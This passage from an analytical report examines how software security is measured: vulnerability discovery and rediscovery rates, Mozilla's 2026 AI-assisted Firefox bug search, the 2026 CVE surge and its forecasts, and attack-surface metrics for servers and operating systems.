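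The decline is therefore fairly well established, but its cause is uncertain. Ozment and Schechter, like Rescorla, had no record of the effort or skill behind the reports. The same fall from 58 to 28 would have occurred if the stock of undiscovered flaws had stayed large and people had spent half as much time on the old code. Ozment and Schechter saw signs that attention does shift in this way. Version 2.4, which introduced security software such as the encryption library OpenSSL, had about 33 reported flaws per million new or altered lines, compared with fewer than nine for the foundational code. They thought the security software might have attracted more searching.

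In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. For each patch, they traced the changed lines back to the release that introduced them. In both products, the number of known flaws per million lines of code fell from release to release, and they concluded that both had become more secure with time. However, the density of flaws in newly written code fluctuated without a clear trend.

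Their measure is biased towards showing improvement. It counts only flaws found by 2020, so people had nine years to find those in a 2011 release but only about one year for a 2019 release. A tenth of the Firefox flaws in the study went unfixed for more than four years. Shi and colleagues acknowledged that the latest releases might contain more flaws than their figures showed, but in 2020 nobody could tell how many more.

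### When two parties find the same flaw

Rediscovery means that two parties independently find the same flaw. It gives another indication of how many flaws there are. Two searchers who pick at random from a small stock will often pick the same flaw, while in a very large stock they will almost never do so. Rescorla expressed the link in a formula. If every remaining flaw is equally likely to be the next one found, the chance that somebody finds a particular flaw within Δt months is

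1 − e^(−Δt/θ)

where θ is the average time to discovery. The pooled ICAT data gave θ = 48.6 months, or a chance of about 22% within a year. Rescorla regarded this as an overestimate. If there is no depletion at all, the stock is in effect infinite and the chance is close to zero.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) measured rediscovery from developers' records. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two parties had reported it or the developer had merged their reports as duplicates. They used only flaws of high or critical severity, except for OpenSSL, where they also included medium-severity flaws.

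| Software | Period | Flaws | Flaws reported by more than one party | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The research organisation RAND published a much lower rate of rediscovery in the same year, which Herr and colleagues cite as 5.76% over a year and less than 1% over 90 days or less. RAND's report, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* by Ablon and Bogart, studied a private collection of vulnerabilities. According to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017), the collection held more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, and 40% of them were still unknown to the public. The average life expectancy of such a flaw was 6.9 years.

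Herr and colleagues attribute much of the gap to differences in data and method. Their records contain flaws that people chose to report, often for a reward, and the researchers looked for a second report of the same flaw before its patch became public. In slides on the RAND study, Ablon defined the collision rate as the share of flaws that others independently discover and disclose within a given time. The RAND flaws came from a collection whose owners had kept them secret. A flaw that others find easily is unlikely to stay in such a collection for long, so the RAND sample probably contains flaws that are harder to find.

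Both rates are averages over flaws that vary widely in how hard they are to find. In Herr and colleagues' data, about 20% of the Chrome flaws reported more than once had at least three reporters, as did about 30% of those in Firefox and Android. Herr and colleagues suggest that such flaws may be easier to find. Rescorla had anticipated this pattern, in which people repeatedly find the obvious flaws and leave a large remainder almost untouched. Firefox's rediscovery rate of 14% could reflect a modest number of similarly hard flaws, or a small number of easy ones and a very large number of hard ones.

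The records also miss some rediscoveries. Once a patch is public, anyone who finds the flaw later has little reason to report it. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until two teams found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's list credits only one of them, so Heartbleed is not one of the two duplicates in the table.

These rates predate AI systems that search for flaws, and there is little evidence on duplicates from 2026. Mozilla checks its AI-found bugs against known issues but gave no duplicate rate in its account of the work. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased as Claude Mythos Preview's finds. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in an entire codebase, so this result is not a rediscovery rate either. Duplicates may become more common, since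 Herr and colleagues observed that many rediscoveries come from people using similar or identical tools, and many searchers now use the same few models.

### Firefox in spring 2026

Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. The number rose to 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and to 423 in April.

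| How people found the bugs fixed in April 2026 | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models, using the same search system | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

Mozilla said only that each of the three middle figures was roughly a third of 111. Of the 271 bugs in the first row, it rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla bases these ratings on the symptoms of a crash, such as a memory error, and assumes that somebody could exploit the bug with enough effort, so a high rating does not mean that anyone has a working exploit. One such bug is usually not enough to compromise the browser, because an attacker would also have to get through its other layers of protection.

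A forecast for April based on the monthly rate of 2025 would have been too low by a factor of 14 to 21. April's fixes also amounted to about a quarter of the 1,630 vulnerabilities Shi and colleagues collected for the nine years to 2020, although the two counts follow different rules.

Mozilla described the bugs as latent, meaning present but unnoticed. In the small sample of reports it published, one bug was 15 years old and another was 20. Both had been in the code for nearly all of the period that Shi and colleagues studied, but neither could appear in their data because nobody had reported them. The low discovery rate in 2025 reflected what the existing searchers could find in the time they had.

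Several things about the search changed at once. Mozilla named more capable models and better techniques for directing them as the main causes. It had earlier tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on high-risk code, but they produced too many false alarms to be useful on a large scale. The system it built in 2026 runs many AI agents in parallel, each examining a particular file in its own temporary virtual machine. The agents write and run test cases to check suspected bugs, and can discard those they cannot reproduce.

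Fixes rose twelvefold between the Claude Opus 4.6 scan for Firefox 148 and the Mythos search for Firefox 150, but some of the increase may come from Mozilla's new system and a wider search rather than the better model. Mozilla built that system only after Anthropic sent it an initial set of bugs in February. Mozilla's first experiments with the system used Opus 4.6 and also found what its engineers called an impressive number of unknown vulnerabilities.

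The number of fixes also depends on how many people can make them. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 Mozilla vulnerability reports to see whether fixes became rarer as flaws ran out. They found that the number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. In spring 2026, more than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. With fewer contributors, the same discoveries would have appeared in the record over a longer period, with a lower peak.

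Even without the AI search system, April would have been unusual. Outside reports and the older internal methods together accounted for about 78 fixes, roughly three times as many as in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla noted that outside reports had risen markedly over the preceding months but did not say how many of the reporters had used AI.

### How much of the jump came from the model

The Firefox figures do not show that Mythos could find flaws that humans could not. Mozilla judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers and reported no entirely new classes of vulnerability, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI. Human experts could presumably have found these bugs, but there had never been enough experts with the time to examine the whole browser so closely.

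Epoch AI assessed the discovery and exploitation of flaws separately. It found a clear advance in exploitation, where Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend on a combined index of benchmarks (90% interval of three to thirteen months). It judged the size of the practical gain in discovery unclear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations had risen to 262% above their 2025 baseline by May, but spending had risen too. Anthropic's programme to secure important software using Mythos Preview included up to $100 million in usage credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for an equally large search.

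The strongest evidence for this view comes from curl, a widely used data transfer library and one of the most heavily audited codebases. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that previous AI systems were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws mattered.

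Curl is only one project, and its result has two possible explanations. The earlier scanners may have removed nearly everything that Mythos could find, which would be the depletion that Rescorla looked for. Or curl may have had few flaws of this kind to begin with, because of its size or the care of its maintainers. Firefox had also been through years of fuzzing and expert review before 2026, but its record did not indicate what the new search would find.

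The old rate of discovery is no more useful as a predictor if spending, rather than the model, explains most of the Firefox jump. The rate of 20 to 30 fixes a month held as long as Mozilla and outside researchers searched with roughly the same methods and resources. This history fits Cowan's point that past records predict well until something external intervenes, but Cowan's examples concerned the people who maintain a product, while the change for Firefox was in the people and tools searching it and took effect within weeks.

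### The next quiet period

Mozilla's clean-up could make a future fall in reports more informative than the earlier low rate was. Suppose a program contains 100 shallow flaws and 200 deep ones, and existing methods find a tenth of the remaining shallow flaws each month but none of the deep ones. After two years, discoveries have fallen below one a month and the program looks nearly clean, although 208 flaws remain. A stronger searcher then finds half of all the remaining flaws each month, starting with 104 in the first month and 52 in the second. After six months about three flaws remain, and the next month brings one or two discoveries.

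The monthly number is slightly higher at the end of the second period than at the end of the first, but the number of remaining flaws is about seventy times smaller. The later quiet period is informative because we know that a searcher able to find deep flaws was still looking. However, the record would look the same if the program also contained 50 flaws that neither searcher could detect, so a quiet period is evidence only about flaws that the methods in use can find.

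Firefox had not reached such a period when Mozilla described the work. Mozilla's engineers wrote that they had not yet found all of the browser's latent bugs. They were also directing the search at selected files and functions, so a fall in discoveries could mean that the agents had exhausted those areas but not examined others. New code would keep adding flaws, although Mozilla planned to have the system scan changes as developers submitted them. To interpret a later decline, an outsider would need information that the monthly totals don't include: which models Mozilla was running, how much of the code they had covered, and how much computation they had used.

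The searcher may also change again. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026. Epoch AI's review, published two days later, described it as modestly better on cyber benchmarks. If a stronger model searched the same code with the same budget and found almost nothing, that would be better evidence of depletion than another month in which the old model found little. The curl result comes close to such a test, because a strong new searcher examined code that other tools had already searched.

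A public record can also show few new flaws while someone keeps others secret. In the RAND collection, about 94% of flaws went a year without anyone else finding and disclosing them. If that rate still holds, even a large effort to find and fix flaws might remove only a small part of those an attacker holds. Defenders can now find hundreds of flaws in a month, so they may find more of the ones attackers hold, but nobody has published a comparable measurement for 2026. For an isolation layer with only a few recorded flaws, a year without new reports could therefore mean that few flaws remain, that few people looked, or that those who found flaws kept them secret.

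Mozilla's logs of the AI search contained some evidence of strength that does not depend on counting discoveries. Firefox runs web page content in a restricted process, and in recent years researchers had reported several ways out of it that relied on the same kind of weakness. Mozilla changed the browser's design to block this route by default instead of repairing each case separately. In the logs, its engineers saw many attempts to use the route, which the change had stopped. Mozilla did not publish the number of attempts.

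A blocked attempt leads to neither a fix nor a CVE entry, so it has no effect on the rate of discovery. Ozment and Schechter noted the same limitation in their study of OpenBSD. OpenBSD's developers had added memory protections that made flaws less severe without removing them, so a count of vulnerabilities did not reflect that work.

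## The 2026 CVE forecast and what a CVE count measures

The simplest candidate for a measure of strength is the number of CVE entries recorded for a product or a year. It is easy to look up and needs no curve. In 2026 the yearly total for all software more than doubled, and comparing it with the forecasts tests how well anyone understands what drives the number.

FIRST (2026), an international association of security response teams, published its forecast on 11 February. The median was 59,427 new CVE entries for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. Its 2025 forecast had missed the actual total by 7.48%, which FIRST presented as evidence of reliability. For 2026, FIRST used a new model designed to cover the range of possible outcomes rather than hit a single figure.

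By 5 December 2026, Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a data set built from the public CVE records, had 109,348 entries for the year, compared with 47,801 for all of 2025. Other counts differ by a few per cent. According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning.

The dates in this table are estimates that spread each of Epoch AI's monthly totals evenly over the month.

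| Forecast for 2026 | Entries | When the count passed it |
|---|---|---|
| FIRST's median, February | 59,427 | about 5 September |
| FIRST's revision, June | about 66,000 | about 18 September |
| Projection cited by a US agency, late September | 96,000 | about 12 November |
| Upper end of FIRST's interval, February | 117,673 | not by 5 December |

With less than four weeks of the year left, the count was still within the February interval, but only 8,325 entries below its upper end. At November's rate, it would pass the upper end around 20 December.

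Even if the 2026 count falls within the 90% interval, the forecast was very imprecise. The ends of the interval are a factor of 1.98 below and above the median of 59,427. The forecast would be correct if the number of CVEs published fell by 37% from 2025, to near its 2023 level, or if it rose by 146%. One year's result also can't show whether the interval was the right width, because a perfectly calibrated 90% interval still misses one year in ten on average.

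The later forecasts were more specific and used more data, but they still failed. The projection of 96,000 was made with three months of the year left and failed about seven weeks later. FIRST had also given a median forecast of 51,018 CVEs for all of 2027, but there were 49,146 in September, October and November 2026 alone.

### The 46% overshoot

Several accounts of the forecast, including APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), say that the CVE count in early 2026 was more than 46% above it. The percentage comes from *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026), an analysis by a member of FIRST's forecasting team. It is based on twelve monthly forecasts that add up to 43,757, not on the median of 59,427. The monthly forecasts predicted 13,873 entries from January to April, and the actual number was 20,293.

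By the end of April, the count was only 2% above 19,809, an even third of the annual median. Monthly medians don't have to add up to the annual median. If a model allows for occasional very high months, the median of the total will usually be larger than the sum of the monthly medians. This may explain part of the gap, but Gamblin does not reconcile the two figures. The monthly baseline of 43,757 also implies a fall from 2025, although FIRST had forecast a record year. Gamblin's new projection of 65,632 was 50% above the monthly baseline but only 10% above the published annual median.

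### Who assigns the entries

Several hundred organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the identifiers. An authority is usually the vendor of the affected product or an outside research group. Authorities differ in what they consider worth an entry and in how many people they have to write entries. Gamblin compared their output in the first four months of 2025 with their output in the same months of 2026.

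| Authority | Jan–Apr 2025 | Jan–Apr 2026 | Gamblin's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 785 | 4,313 | larger team; entries for old advisories |
| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 | entries for flaws no other authority had claimed |
| Linux kernel | 804 | 1,022 | steady growth |
| Mozilla | 73 | 176 | partly AI-driven search |
| Patchstack | 3,219 | 1,828 | fewer disclosures for WordPress plugins |
| MITRE | 1,823 | 1,293 | other authorities now number their own products |

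GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, added 3,528 entries, about four-fifths of the net increase across all authorities by Epoch AI's totals. Gamblin attributes the rise to a campaign to give CVE identifiers to flaws that GitHub had previously listed only in its own advisory database. Those flaws were already public, so the new entries enlarged the catalogue without disclosing anything new. The entries also carry the date the catalogue published them rather than the date the flaws were discovered, which would distort any discovery curve fitted to them.

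Office routine affects the count too. On 25 March, 619 entries appeared because three authorities happened to publish large batches on the same day. Tuesdays and Wednesdays accounted for 42.8% of the entries in those four months, and weekends for 8.1%. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), a dip often means that people were on holiday or ill.

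The Linux kernel shows how much a single policy can affect a CVE count, and it matters for containment because every container shares its host's kernel. The kernel's developers became a numbering authority in February 2024. They began assigning entries to thousands of bug fixes they had copied into older versions, as Epoch AI notes. According to the kernel's documentation, almost any bug at that level might be exploitable, even if nobody can see how when the fix is made. Under this policy most fixes can qualify for an entry, whereas a project that waits for proof of a security effect will publish far fewer for code of the same quality.

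Another policy changed what CVE entries contain. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the National Vulnerability Database, used to add severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records, a step called enrichment. According to Tenable's *Why the approaching flood of vulnerabilities changes everything* (2026), NIST limited enrichment to three categories on 15 April 2026: flaws the US government lists as exploited, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software an executive order defines as critical. The decision doesn't change the total number of CVEs, but anyone who uses NIST's data to count the serious flaws in one product may now miss entries that have no score or product name.

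Scoring can also distort a trend in the other direction. Epoch AI uses the numbering authority's score where one exists. It had no score for 56% of the entries published in December 2021 and 9% of those published in November 2026. Monthly critical entries rose from 132 to 1,439 between those dates, and some of that rise must come from authorities scoring entries they would once have left unscored.

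### Cataloguing and AI-driven discovery

On 5 May 2026, using data through April, Gamblin attributed the overshoot almost entirely to the larger operations at GitHub and VulnCheck. Flaws discovered by AI made up less than 1% of the volume. Gamblin expected growth to level off once GitHub had worked through its old advisories.

GitHub gave a different account in April. According to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026), vulnerability reports on the platform had quadrupled from one 90-day period to the next. The number of people reporting and the number of projects they reported on had both more than doubled, and no one person accounted for more than about 3% of the reports. Work on old advisories would not bring in new reporters. Both accounts can be right, though, because GitHub counted incoming reports and Gamblin counted published entries, and a report may become an entry much later or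 not at all.

FIRST's June update, which Gamblin co-wrote, put more weight on discovery. According to Help Net Security's summary, the update named AI tools as the main cause and cataloguing as a secondary one. By November, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck had told The Register that AI-assisted search accounted for "a majority of what we're seeing", according to Cornelißen.

VulnCheck's own tally, published on 9 November in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), credits Anthropic with 442 of the year's 93,450 entries, or about 0.5%. This need not contradict Bressers's "majority", because Anthropic is only one source of AI tools, and the article says that AI discovery extends well beyond any single model. Credits also miss some of Anthropic's contribution. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco use its Mythos model to search their own software, and Cornelißen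 (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the flaws they find and quietly patch never appear in Anthropic's public ledger. The tally is therefore a minimum even for Anthropic, and Bressers's "majority" is a judgement rather than a count of entries.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in dates. From January to April, CVE publication was 27% higher than a year earlier, and a cataloguing campaign at one organisation could account for most of the increase. In November, publication was 5.7 times as high as a year earlier. In May, Gamblin had projected 5,593 entries for November, about a third of the actual 17,223.

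Counts from vendors that number flaws in their own products also suggest that discovery increased, because GitHub's old advisories do not affect them. Poleg's dashboard tracks twenty large vendors, whose high and critical entries rose from 433 in July 2025 to 2,363 in July 2026. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) uses a different group of organisations and reports about 1,300 such entries in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Poleg cautions that the rise was already under way in February and that vendors' reporting practices differ. Cataloguing probably explains most of the early increase, and discovery probably explains much more of the later one. The exact share due to AI is unknown because a CVE record does not have to name the tool that found the flaw.

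SecurityBrief reported that Éireann Leverett, who leads FIRST's forecasting team, attributed the surge to a better ability to find flaws, not to software suddenly becoming less secure. Most of the flaws already existed. CVE counts are also an unreliable way to compare the strength of products. A high count can result from close scrutiny or, as The Stack notes, from a mature programme that rewards people for reporting flaws. A neglected product may have a low count because few people look for its flaws or report them.

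### More disclosures, more exploitation

If the extra entries were mostly harmless, a count of flaws that attackers have used might be a better indicator. FIRST's forecasters took this approach. Gamblin called an entry actionable if it was in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities or a statistical scoring system gave it more than a 10% chance of exploitation. For May to December, Gamblin projected 7,773 new entries from GitHub, 47 of them actionable. The June update concluded that the number needing urgent action was staying flat while the total climbed.

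Google's figures from September are less reassuring. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), gives 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August. In those eight months, Google recorded 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about 67% in the monthly average. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's increase as almost 100%, presumably from a different comparison period. In Epoch AI's data, the monthly average of new entries rose by 79% between 2025 and the first eight months of 2026, so exploitation grew almost as fast as disclosure.

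VulnCheck's data are consistent with this. Cornelißen reports that the exploited share of new entries has stayed at about 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws rises with the total. The median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But an earlier VulnCheck comparison, reported by The Next Web, showed little change in rapid exploitation. Roughly 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025.

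Counts of exploited flaws vary widely by source. Google recorded 141 over eight months, while Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogues, showed 674 new listings for the same period. VulnCheck's catalogue had 1,363 for the year by mid-November. Zero Day Clock also deliberately omits the ratio of exploited flaws to published ones. The CVE programme has allowed more organisations to issue identifiers, which increases the number of entries but not the number of attacks, so the exploited share could fall without anyone becoming safer.

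Disclosure can also lead to exploitation. Google's researchers found that attackers were using AI to study patches and published details of flaws, and the researchers thought this might be easier than finding new ones. In one case, an AI research agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven.

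An exploitation count is also an imperfect measure of a containment boundary, because it depends on which targets attackers choose and which attacks people notice. Google found that attackers still concentrated on equipment at the edge of company networks and on exposed business services. A flaw in a virtual machine monitor could be easy to exploit and still be missing from every catalogue of exploited flaws because attackers had more profitable targets.

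### Selection, publication and abstraction

Specialists had described most of these problems long before the surge. In a 2013 talk, *Buying Into the Bias*, Steve Christey, who edited the CVE list, and Brian Martin, who worked on a competing database, criticised the routine use of vulnerability totals to compare products and vendors. They described several kinds of bias, three of which apply directly to the 2026 count.

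The CVE record has a selection bias because researchers choose what to examine based on their tools, their interests and the prospect of a reward. APNIC observes that many open-source projects are only now, in 2026, receiving sustained attention. A fall in rewards can reduce that attention. According to CIS's *Security Stagflation*, curl ended its paid bounty after poor and AI-assisted reports overwhelmed it, and a large bounty programme for open-source software paused new submissions.

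Publication bias concerns which discoveries reach the record. By 2 November, Anthropic's ledger contained 37,966 findings, of which the company had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Some of the unpublished findings may never merit a CVE entry. VulnCheck found that, of 34 published reports about curl from Anthropic's scanner for open-source projects, the maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and not yet assessed nine. A count of findings would treat all 34 alike, while a count of CVE entries omits real flaws that have not yet been assessed or disclosed.

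Abstraction bias comes from the way a database divides flaws into entries, which is why the totals for Firefox 150 differed more than sixfold.

A defender of CVE counts can reply that these objections apply to comparisons between products, and that a count is still useful for following one product under one stable policy. The reply is partly right. The number of entries in a year can be broken down as follows:

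entries = flaws present × share found × share published × entries per published flaw

A stable policy keeps the last two factors roughly constant, so the count is roughly proportional to the product of the first two. The count alone can't show which of those two changed. Suppose a program contains 400 flaws and researchers find 5% of them in a year. If each gets one entry, the count is 20. The developers fix those 20 and introduce no new ones, but the following year better tools find 20% of the remaining 380. The count rises to 76, almost four times as many, although the program has 20 fewer flaws.

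Firefox's record in 2026 resembles this example, since the surge came from a new search that turned up old bugs. The Linux kernel's 27% rise in entries between the first four months of 2025 and the same months of 2026 is harder to interpret. Both periods came after the policy change, but stronger search tools became available over that time, so the rise could mean more flaws, better searching or both. The policy change also led developers to number thousands of older fixes, which raised the totals for 2024 and 2025, so a later decline might only mean that they had finished catching up.

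Policies don't stay the same for long. Cornelißen reports that since 26 October 2026, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues and kept its private channel for serious ones. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were of low or medium severity. The change may affect who reports flaws and how many they report, even if curl's rules for assigning CVE entries remain the same.

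The reply holds for planning. If a team maintains one product, with the same rules and about the same amount of searching each year, it can use last year's count to estimate how many fixes it will need to prepare. Firefox's steady monthly total in 2025 was useful in this way until the search changed.

The reply does not help an operator choosing between isolation layers, because the operator is comparing different products. A container depends on a kernel whose developers published 1,022 entries in four months under a generous numbering policy. A small virtual machine monitor may have a handful in its whole history, but it usually runs on a Linux host too, and some of the same kernel flaws could affect it. The kernel's total also includes entries for code that a particular server never runs. An entry for a driver the server does not load counts as much as one for a system call that every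 container can use.

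## Attack surface as a measure, from server software to system calls

Discovery curves, past rates and CVE counts are based on flaws that somebody has found, so they change with the amount of searching. The attack surface is the set of entry points, channels and data through which an attacker can interact with a system. An analyst can measure it even for a product that nobody has searched for flaws, and an operator can shrink it by turning off parts of the system.

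### Twenty ways into Windows

Michael Howard of Microsoft listed 17 features that attackers often used against Windows, such as open network sockets and enabled guest accounts. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, added three more and computed a weighted total for several versions of Windows. An open socket adds 1.0 to the total. A service (a program that runs in the background) adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and 0.9 if it has administrator rights, so a service with both properties adds 2.1.

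They also scored two versions of Windows after applying Microsoft's security checklists for its web server. The total for Windows NT 4.0 fell from 598.3 to 395.4, and the total for Windows 2000 fell from 342.2 to 305.1. The Code Red worm did not affect systems locked down this way, but it did affect many default installations of Windows 2000, whose owners often did not know they were running a web server. The safer configuration of each version therefore had the lower score. The scores did not correctly rank configurations across versions for this worm, because locked-down NT 4.0 escaped it despite scoring higher than default Windows 2000 (395.4 against 342.2).

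Howard and colleagues warned against relying heavily on the totals, because a system with many open sockets and no weak accounts can have the same total as one with many weak accounts and no open sockets. They preferred to compare each category separately, and only between versions of the same system. They called ranking Windows against Linux "a big mistake", because the lists of features and the likely attackers differ. A score also applies to only one configuration, and an owner who turns features back on loses the benefit of having them off.

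The weights came from Howard's knowledge of Windows. When Manadhata and Wing tried the method on four versions of Linux, they found no systematic way to choose weights, so they counted all 14 of their categories equally.

### Methods, channels and data

Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System’s Attack Surface*, replaced the expert's list with general definitions. They divide the surface into three kinds of resource:

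- Methods are functions in the program's code. A method is an entry point if it receives data from outside the program and an exit point if it sends data out, whether directly or through other methods.
- Channels are the means of connecting to the program, such as a network socket.
- Untrusted data items are lasting items, such as files, that both the program and the attacker can use.

Each resource contributes to the attack surface its damage potential divided by the attacker's effort. A method's damage potential depends on the privilege with which it runs, because an attacker who takes over the method gains that privilege. A channel's depends on its protocol, and a data item's on its type. Effort depends only on the access rights an attacker must acquire before using the resource, not on the hours needed to find a flaw or write an exploit.

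The analyst assigns a number to each level of privilege and access, then adds up the ratios:

attack surface = ⟨Σ d(m)/e(m), Σ d(c)/e(c), Σ d(i)/e(i)⟩

Here d is damage potential, e is effort, and the three sums run over the methods m, the channels c and the data items i. The analyst compares the three sums one at a time.

### Two file-transfer servers

In *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) applied the formula to ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, two programs that let users transfer files to and from a server. They scored privilege as 5 for root (full control of the machine), 4 for ProFTPD's special account, and 3 for an ordinary logged-in user. They scored access as 5 for root rights, 3 for a login, and 1 for anonymous, guest or no login.

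| Server | Method runs as | Access needed | Entry and exit points | Ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProFTPD | root | root | 16 | 5/5 | 16.00 |
| ProFTPD | root | login | 25 | 5/3 | 41.67 |
| ProFTPD | root | none | 27 | 5/1 | 135.00 |
| ProFTPD | special account | login | 10 | 4/3 | 13.33 |
| ProFTPD | special account | none or anonymous | 29 | 4/1 | 116.00 |
| Wu-FTPD | root | login | 11 | 5/3 | 18.33 |
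| Wu-FTPD | root | none | 39 | 5/1 | 195.00 |
| Wu-FTPD | ordinary user | login | 14 | 3/3 | 14.00 |
| Wu-FTPD | ordinary user | anonymous or guest | 55 | 3/1 | 165.00 |

The method contributions add up to 322.00 for ProFTPD and 392.33 for Wu-FTPD. (The paper's printed total for ProFTPD is 312.99, which does not match its counts and weights, but the ranking is the same.) Each server opens one network channel, for a channel total of 1.00. The data totals are 18.90 for ProFTPD and 17.60 for Wu-FTPD. Because ProFTPD has the smaller surface for methods but a slightly larger one for data, an operator has to decide which matters more.

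The counts are also incomplete. Manadhata and colleagues found entry and exit points by searching the code for calls to standard input and output functions. They had no tool to trace data from one method to the next, so they left out the indirect entry points of both servers.

The servers' ranking on methods depends on the weights. Manadhata and colleagues varied the gap between successive levels of privilege and access from 1 to 20. With a privilege gap of 2 and an access gap of 17, ProFTPD scored 349.7 and Wu-FTPD 444.6. With a privilege gap of 17 and an access gap of 6, ProFTPD scored higher, at 1,785.3 to Wu-FTPD's 1,672.1. Large privilege gaps raise ProFTPD's score more because many of its methods run under the special account, while Wu-FTPD's run as an ordinary user. In the same test on two mail servers, the ranking stayed the same for almost all weights because one server had far more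 entry and exit points than the other.

Manadhata and colleagues advised users to choose medium gaps for privilege and medium or large ones for access, so that both factors could influence the result. That balance is not evidence that attackers weigh privilege and access in those proportions. These two servers are so close that the choice of weights decides which one looks safer.

### More possible attacks, unknown odds

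Manadhata and Wing also proved a theorem about the surface. They modelled the program, the attacker and the rest of the environment as machines that exchange inputs and outputs. A potential attack is any sequence of actions in this combined system that includes at least one of the program's inputs or outputs. Suppose program A has every resource in program B's attack surface and at least one more, and the two are otherwise identical. Then

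attacks(A) ⊃ attacks(B)

In words, every potential attack on B is also possible on A, and A permits at least one that B does not. The proof first shows that any method that works in B also works in the corresponding state of A, so A can reproduce every sequence that B permits. It then shows that the additional method appears in at least one sequence of A, which B cannot reproduce because it lacks that method.

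A second theorem covers two programs, A and B, with the same resources but different ratios. If a method runs with more privilege or needs fewer access rights in A than in B, then every potential attack on B is also possible on A. The two programs may permit exactly the same attacks, so this result is weaker than the first.

Neither theorem concerns the probability that an attack succeeds. An ordinary customer's login counts as a potential attack, because it sends input to the program. The model does not represent software flaws or the attacker's skill and resources. Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007) write in *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface* that the measurement represents a system's "exposure" to attacks and not the quality of its code.

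To turn exposure into risk, an analyst would multiply each ratio by p, the probability that the resource leads to an exploitable flaw:

risk from methods = Σ p(m) × d(m)/e(m)

Manadhata and Wing gave this formula but considered p too hard to estimate. They set it to 1 for every resource, cautiously assuming that any method might have an undiscovered flaw. A method that experts have tested for decades therefore counts as much as one written last week if both have the same privilege and access rights.

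The assumption can reverse a comparison. Suppose one program has 100 entry points, each with a 0.01% chance of an exploitable flaw, and another has 10 entry points, each with a 5% chance. If the chances are independent, the first program has about a 1% chance of at least one flaw and the second about 40%, although the first has ten times as many entry points. Manadhata and Wing discuss a related problem, in which a system with 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, scores higher than a system with a single entry point with a ratio of 999, even though the first system seems safer. They did not expect such extreme differences between similar systems.

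### Attempts at validation

In an early check, Manadhata and Wing's *An Attack Surface Metric* counted how often the same two file-transfer servers appeared in three public sources of vulnerability reports. Wu-FTPD appeared more often, as they had expected from its larger surface for methods. But a random guess would order a single pair correctly half the time, and the number of reports also depends on how closely people examine each product.

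Manadhata and colleagues then surveyed twenty experienced Linux administrators. Nearly all agreed that methods and channels were the right things to measure (95% for each), and 85% agreed about data. Seventy percent accepted the ratio of damage to effort as a sign of how likely attackers are to use a resource, but only 45% thought that a channel's protocol or a data item's type indicated the possible damage. The survey shows that practitioners found most of the method reasonable, but it doesn't show that the method predicts attacks.

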